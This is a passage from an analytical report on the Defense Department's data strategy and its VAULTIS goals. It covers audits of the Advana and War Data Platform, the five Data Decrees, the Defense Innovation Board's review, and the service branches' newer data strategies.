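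On senior leader decision support, the audit reports that senior leaders' staff could identify only "limited examples" of those leaders routinely using Advana's non-financial data. The audit does not report how many staff were asked, and leaders may well use figures without knowing where they came from. Financial data was also outside the audit's scope. Still, nearly six years after DoD promised its leaders live data, this is weak evidence of success. The decisions mentioned in the audit concerned munitions and the time needed to refill stocks, where a wrong figure could do real damage.

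#### The dispute over who checks the data

The auditors made 12 recommendations. Management said it agreed with seven and rejected four, and its answer to the other is redacted. The Inspector General found only two replies sufficient, those on processing access forms and reviewing ordinary users' accounts. For several of the other recommendations it agreed with, management described existing procedures without showing that they fixed the fault. Management's defense on the access forms was reasonable. It said they were four years old and predated the current process.

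The more important disagreement was over who should check the data. Management argued that Advana provides tools and connections, and that each connection needs its own quality rules. It said that data stewards know what those rules should be, and that the users who build a connection should apply them. Management refused to add a banner warning that data might be inaccurate, but conceded that "every major DoW data source system contains inaccurate or incomplete data." The Inspector General replied that the platform's owner must validate whatever enters it, and that a decision-maker may not know about the errors.

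Management is right that a central office cannot know what every field in hundreds of systems should contain. But the CDAO already ran validation checks on data from financial systems, so central checks are possible, and a warning banner requires no knowledge of the fields. If everyone relies on someone else to check the data, a user who did not build the connection cannot tell whether anyone has.

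Management also wanted fewer data sharing agreements, because it aims to let any authorized user use data for any authorized purpose. This aim applies the "responsibility to provide," but it makes Advana's accessibility conflict with its trustworthiness. DoD could drop the agreements' restrictions on use and keep their rules on who fixes errors, but management did not propose this.

The auditors did not check the accuracy of the data in the source systems or of anything Advana produced from it, so the audit does not establish that Advana's data was wrong. They measured the platform against security controls, not the VAULTIS goals, though the missing checks are clearly relevant to whether the data is trustworthy.

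### The financial audit

The results for financial data were better. Later in 2026 the Department of War announced that an independent examination had resulted in a clean opinion on the War Data Platform's controls over financial reporting from November 17, 2025, to June 30, 2026. A former official quoted anonymously by DefenseScoop said Advana had received an adverse opinion in 2025. If so, this was a quick recovery. The clean opinion does not contradict the Inspector General's findings, which covered other data in an earlier period. Outside accountants examine the financial connections every year, which may be why DoD put stronger controls on them.

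DoD as a whole has failed its financial audit eight times and is aiming for a clean opinion on its fiscal 2028 statements. In November 2026 it reported that clean opinions covered about 56 percent of its assets, a majority for the first time (Vincent, 2026, *Major changes to Pentagon’s financial auditing strategy hinge on War Data Platform*). It is unclear how much of this was due to the platform.

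Jules Hurst, the Comptroller, said DoD could not modernize all its old systems in two years. Instead, the department identified 70 systems that hold most of its financial data and set up regular feeds from them into the War Data Platform. Software there reconciles the transactions, checking that each moves accurately and completely from one system to the next. Until 2028, DoD will give less priority to "material weaknesses", which are flaws in controls serious enough to let a major error go unnoticed.

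This approach is data-centric in the strategy's sense because it separates the data from the systems that created it. It is also a sensible way to meet a deadline. But the old systems can keep producing errors, which DoD will have to find and correct each time. Reconciliation can catch a payment that appears in one system and not another, but it is much less likely to catch a payment that nobody recorded or a wrong amount that both systems share. A clean opinion in 2028 would therefore show that the financial statements were reliable, not that DoD had fixed the systems behind them. Hurst says the department still intends to fix the weaknesses over the long term.

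### The integration contract

DoD has also had trouble deciding who should build the platform. In 2021 it gave the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton a five-year, $647 million contract to expand Advana. Three years later it proposed follow-on contracts worth up to $15 billion over a decade. It canceled the proposal in July 2025, after many senior staff had left the CDAO. On June 25, 2026, the government chose Accenture Federal Services to integrate the War Data Platform, in a deal worth up to $821 million over five years.

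A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that DoD was hiring the same type of firm, and many of the same people, that had caused Advana's problems. The official also objected that the contract would pay for consultants' labor when government policy favored fixed prices and measurable results. Benjamin Jensen of CSIS asked why this contract should succeed when earlier ones had not produced an integrated set of data for military planning.

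DoD answered that the competition had been fair and open, with more than 50 companies eligible under the arrangement. It said the contract would use mixed pricing in its first year and then move to fixed prices, and that the first task order would deliver measurable results within six months. Stanley had also defended the platform itself in June, saying it had added dozens of new data feeds during the Iran war as commanders asked for them.

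The harshest criticism came from an anonymous source. DoD has not published the measures it will use to judge the contractor. If the six months run from the award, the first results are due in late December 2026.

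## How the strategy was received, enforced and succeeded

Reporters who covered the strategy's release in October 2020 noticed that it contained little about implementation. Nextgov called it "light on specific details", a fair description because DoD had deliberately removed them. Federal News Network's *DoD to establish data commandments based on new strategy* focused more on the disorder DoD was trying to govern. The services and agencies had been running their own data programs for about five years, which had created "what some may call the wild west of data."

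In the strategy, DoD told its components to write implementation plans. A defense official who briefed Nextgov and other outlets anonymously said that each of the seven goals would also eventually get key performance indicators, and that DoD would publish "a list of data commandments" in a decision memo. The indicators might count the data sets DoD had cataloged, the official said, or test how well one agency's "data fabric" (the software layer connecting its data sources) worked with another's, but the "real test" was whether forces operated faster. A count of cataloged data sets is easy to collect but doesn't show whether anyone can use them. Speed matters more, but it also depends on weapons, training and much else.

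In *A Plea to the Private Sector* (2022), Brian Platz called VAULTIS a "superlative" way of thinking for businesses to copy. Platz had a commercial interest, because the article recommends linked data and provable provenance, and he is co-chief executive of Fluree, which makes a database for linking data sets and recording their history. He praised the strategy's text but offered no evidence about its results.

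DoD kept its promises unevenly. The commandments appeared within seven months. Some component plans also appeared. *Building a DoD Data Economy*, a January 2024 study by the Defense Innovation Board, an outside advisory panel, lists in its notes a Navy department document on "actions to data advantage" from June 2021 and an Army data plan from October 2022. The indicators took longest, and in November 2023 DoD was still writing that they "will be established".

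### The five Data Decrees

On May 5, 2021, Deputy Secretary of Defense Hicks signed *Creating Data Advantage*, a three-page memo containing five "DoD Data Decrees". The memo does not link the decrees to particular VAULTIS goals, but most of the links are easy to infer.

| Decree | Goals it mainly supports |
|---|---|
| 1. Maximize data sharing and the rights to use data, because all DoD data is an enterprise resource | Accessible |
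| 2. Publish data assets in DoD's federated catalog, with common interface specifications | Visible; partly Understandable and Interoperable |
| 3. Use automated, machine-readable interfaces that other systems can reach, built on non-proprietary industry standards | Accessible, Interoperable |
| 4. Store data so that it does not depend on particular hardware or software | Accessible, Interoperable |
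| 5. Follow industry's best practices for authentication, access management, encryption and monitoring | Secure |

A federated catalog combines entries from catalogs the components keep themselves. The fourth decree is closest to the strategy's idea of being data-centric because it is meant to let data outlast the program that created it.

No decree covers linking records or data quality. Hicks told leaders in the memo's opening paragraph to achieve all seven goals, but a program office could obey every decree and still publish inaccurate data, as long as it was secure and well documented. The decrees may omit these two areas because compliance is harder to check. An inspector can see whether a system has an open interface, but needs knowledge of the subject to judge whether its data is accurate.

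The second decree is also broader than the official had suggested in 2020. The official said DoD would first have to identify its important data, because trying to save and curate everything would be "a fool's errand". Hicks ordered components to publish their data assets without limiting the order to important data.

The memo made the CDO responsible for data policy and for overseeing the strategy. However, the CDO could only "facilitate the adjudication" of disputes over access, not decide them. Hicks also made Advana the single authoritative analytics platform for the secretary, the deputy secretary and their principal staff. Using another platform required approval from both the DoD CDO and the component's own CDO.

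The memo set deadlines only for the CDO, who had to give Hicks a series of reports and plans between June 15 and October 1 on matters such as DoD's existing data platforms and gaps in its workforce's skills. It set no deadline for components to publish their catalogs or replace their interfaces, and no penalty for failing to do so.

### From the CDO to the Super Intelligence Office

One of those reports, FedScoop noted, covered separating the CDO from the chief information officer (CIO). Hicks created the CDAO in December 2021. It absorbed the CDO's office, Advana, Project Maven, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and the Defense Digital Service, a team of technologists. At first, the CDO still reported to the CIO, as the 2020 defense policy act required. Congress removed that requirement in the act for fiscal 2023, and the CDO and CDAO, by then effectively one office, reported directly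 to the deputy secretary.

The Defense Innovation Board found that people often took the CDAO for an AI office and did not realize it also managed data. The department renamed it the Super Intelligence Office on November 13, 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), after the president ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The new name is unlikely to reduce the confusion. The office kept its programs, including the War Data Platform, but Vincent found that the office's redesigned website named only two officials, and Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running Maven.

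### The 2023 strategy

The Department of Defense wrote that its *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* "builds upon and supersedes" both the 2020 strategy and the department's 2018 AI strategy. The new strategy kept the seven VAULTIS definitions and described components' existing plans as "still sound".

However, VAULTIS moved from its central position to an appendix, where questions for data owners replaced the 34 objectives. The main text is organized around an "AI Hierarchy of Needs", a pyramid with good data at the bottom, analytics in the middle and responsible AI at the top. DoD had presented good data in 2020 as necessary for every kind of decision, but by 2023 it was presenting data more as the foundation for AI.

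DoD also changed its method. Components were to treat data as a product, meaning that someone designs and maintains it for its users. Responsibility would go to "data domains", each covering a subject area, rather than to a central team. Components would choose which data sets to improve first based on their relevance and value to the mission, which restored the priority-setting missing from the second decree. The infrastructure would stay federated too. Organizations with common needs would share services, but those with highly specialized needs could keep their own.

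Components had 60 days to name an office responsible for the strategy, and would then tailor their work to their own assessments of their data maturity. This flexibility was a sensible response to the variety of DoD's components, but it made progress harder to judge from outside. Until DoD had the promised indicators, it would have little to compare those assessments with.

### The Defense Innovation Board's verdict

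The Defense Innovation Board advises the secretary of defense and other senior leaders. Its members, led by the businessman and former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg, included former officials and technology executives. Over 90 days, the board spoke with almost 100 data leaders across the department, and with companies, universities and research institutions.

The board concluded that components had found the earlier strategies and the decrees hard to put into practice "owing to unfocused implementation". Access to data was still the main obstacle. DoD's guidance described an end state but did not give enough policy or technical instruction to reach it. The decrees had helped centralize data management faster, but too many systems used by forces in the field still had no APIs. The board learned that mailing a large data set was sometimes the fastest and most reliable way to move it.

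In interviews, one service member said airmen had brought in ideas for apps, some already coded, but would go back to pen and paper when cybersecurity staff asked what would happen if the Russians got into the database. A naval architect said most data from ship-model tests before the 1990s existed only on paper in repositories that nobody could get into.

The board's most original finding was that contractors often lose revenue by opening their systems. The decrees bind government offices, but contractors build many of the systems, and a contractor that opens its interfaces makes it easier for a rival to win the next job. The board wanted Congress to require every DoD vendor agreement to cover data rights and interoperability. It also proposed royalties for companies that share data, and profits for those that host other firms' software on their platforms. DoD would presumably pay for some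 of this through higher prices, but the money would go toward the openness it says it wants.

The board also wanted the CDAO's head to work at the Pentagon instead of on the West Coast, and the deputy secretary to clarify the office's powers over data. It recommended that each service's chief data officer report to the service's secretary and military chief, not to its CIO. It proposed a military career track for data officers because people who learned data skills often had no job that used them. It did not want a single data standard for the whole department because it thought one would be too rigid.

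The board also urged Hicks to direct a move from "need to know" to "responsibility to provide". DoD had announced the same change more than three years earlier, in the strategy, so the recommendation is evidence that little had happened.

The study relies heavily on anonymous interviews, and the board did not measure how many systems lacked APIs or how often requests for data failed. Frustrated people may also have been more eager to talk. But GAO and the Inspector General later found related problems by other methods, which makes the board's general picture more credible. The board wrote that "DoD does not need more data strategies" and wanted leaders to carry out the ones they had.

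### The 2026 order to enforce the decrees

In the AI strategy memo he signed on January 9, the secretary directed the CDAO to enforce the decrees and every component to comply with them (Department of War, 2026). Components had 30 days, until February 8, to deliver their current data catalogs for all classification levels. The under secretary for intelligence had the same period to set up ways of using intelligence data. Program managers buying AI must also enforce the decrees and obtain enough documentation for another company to connect to the system without the original contractor's help.

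The memo gave the CDAO much stronger powers in disputes over access. The office may now direct the release of any of the department's data to cleared users with a valid purpose. A component that refuses a CDAO request has seven days to justify itself to the under secretary for research and engineering, who either resolves the dispute or refers it to the deputy secretary. This is the nearest DoD has come to making "responsibility to provide" an enforceable rule, because the holder of the data now has to defend a refusal. The power must still be "consistent with security guidelines", so the broad security exception remains.

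The secretary had to order compliance more than four and a half years after Hicks issued the decrees, which suggests that many components had not complied. His instructions on data cover catalogs, interfaces and access but, like hers, omit accuracy. He also did not mention VAULTIS.

### The Air Force's account of its own data

On April 20, 2026, the Department of the Air Force, which includes the Space Force, announced a new data strategy in *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance*. The strategy adopts all seven VAULTIS goals, but the department admits that poor tagging and cataloging "have rendered most of the DAF's data undiscoverable and inaccessible" (Department of the Air Force, 2026).

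Much of the rest of its diagnosis resembles that of the 2020 strategy. The department has no self-service catalog for its data as a whole, though it published this strategy ten weeks after the secretary's deadline for catalogs. He had asked only for current catalogs, so the Air Force could have complied by sending incomplete ones. Its systems lack common definitions. Some staff depend on central platforms whose feeds are often incomplete because each was built for a particular use. Others connect systems directly to one another, which causes delays, duplicate data and security worries. The department also complains that interest in attractive displays has competed with attention to the underlying data, leading to "flawed insights".

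The Air Force also lists an "inability to measure data readiness" among its failings, so "most" can't be a precise figure. An office asking for money and authority also has some reason to describe the present as bleak. Still, few departments would exaggerate such a failure in a public document signed by their own secretary. The Air Force fell short even though it had issued a policy directive on managing data in February 2020 and an instruction on sharing and stewardship in April 2021. It now blames weak standards and enforcement, too little attention from senior leaders and a shortage of money and staff. Practitioners also struggled to keep up with excessive, complex guidance.

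#### The remedy: a data mesh

The Air Force plans to adopt a "data mesh", the decentralized approach that DoD favored in 2023. Each subject area will become a data domain, run by the people who know the data best and led by a general or senior civilian called a Domain Principal. Each domain will be responsible for the quality of its data and for ensuring that the data meets both common standards and the domain's own.

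Suppose a planner wants to know how many tanker aircraft a base can fly next week. Specialists in a maintenance domain would already have defined "ready to fly", checked the records and published them as a data product with a description and an API. A central catalog would hold the description, while the records stayed where they were. The planner would find the entry, request the data through a central gateway that checks the planner's identity and role, and receive it directly from the domain's system. The Air Force's chief data and AI officer would run the catalog and gateway and monitor whether domains followed the standards.

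The Air Force gives the main responsibility for checking data to the people closest to it, as Advana's managers did in their dispute with the Inspector General. But it also names a senior person to answer for each domain, which is an improvement because users at least know who is responsible for a bad figure.

The plan has several weak points. Domains could each publish good data that nobody can combine, so the Air Force wants a common ontology, a shared model of what its data describes and how those things relate. This would let software match a "tail number" in maintenance records to an "aircraft ID" in flight schedules, for example. But the department is short of people who can build an ontology. Funding is also a problem, because central money covers the catalog but Domain Principals must make sure their own data sources get enough, and a general who has to choose between cleaning up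 records and repairing aircraft will often choose the repairs.

The Air Force also aims to raise the percentage of its data that authorized users can readily access and the percentage with documented quality measures. It promises milestones and expects the strategy to guide its work into 2031, but it gives no targets for either percentage and no starting figures, without which it could not show in 2031 how much had changed.

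Two details fall short of what DoD wanted in 2020. The catalog will make data discoverable according to "need-to-know security requirements", a rule DoD had said it was abandoning. The Air Force also plans role-based access control, which grants access according to a person's job and is usually less precise than the attribute-based control in the 2020 strategy.

### The Army, the Navy and the strategy still to come

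The Army has also used VAULTIS. An account of its data work published by INFORMS (2026), a professional society for operations research, calls the VAULTIS principles "crucial" and describes the 2020 strategy as one of the foundations of the Army's move from a network-centric to a data-centric model. This shows that the strategy influenced the Army's planning, but not that the Army's data improved.

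The Department of the Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026) announced a combined data and AI strategy in July 2026, effective immediately. The announcement's title recalls Norquist's instruction to treat data as a weapon system. The Marine Corps, part of the department, has also divided its data into domains, under the December directive that Harper described. But it sends data to shared platforms by default, while the Air Force intends to leave data with the domains.

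DoD may soon replace its department-wide data strategy again. The Department of the Air Force refers to a "2026 Data Strategy for the Department of War" as pending, and its officials reviewed a draft to make sure their own strategy agreed with it. DoD does not appear to have published the final version as of early December 2026, so the 2023 strategy remains the latest for the whole department. It is not yet clear whether the new strategy will keep the VAULTIS goals, but the Air Force kept all seven after seeing the draft, which suggests that the draft did not abandon them.
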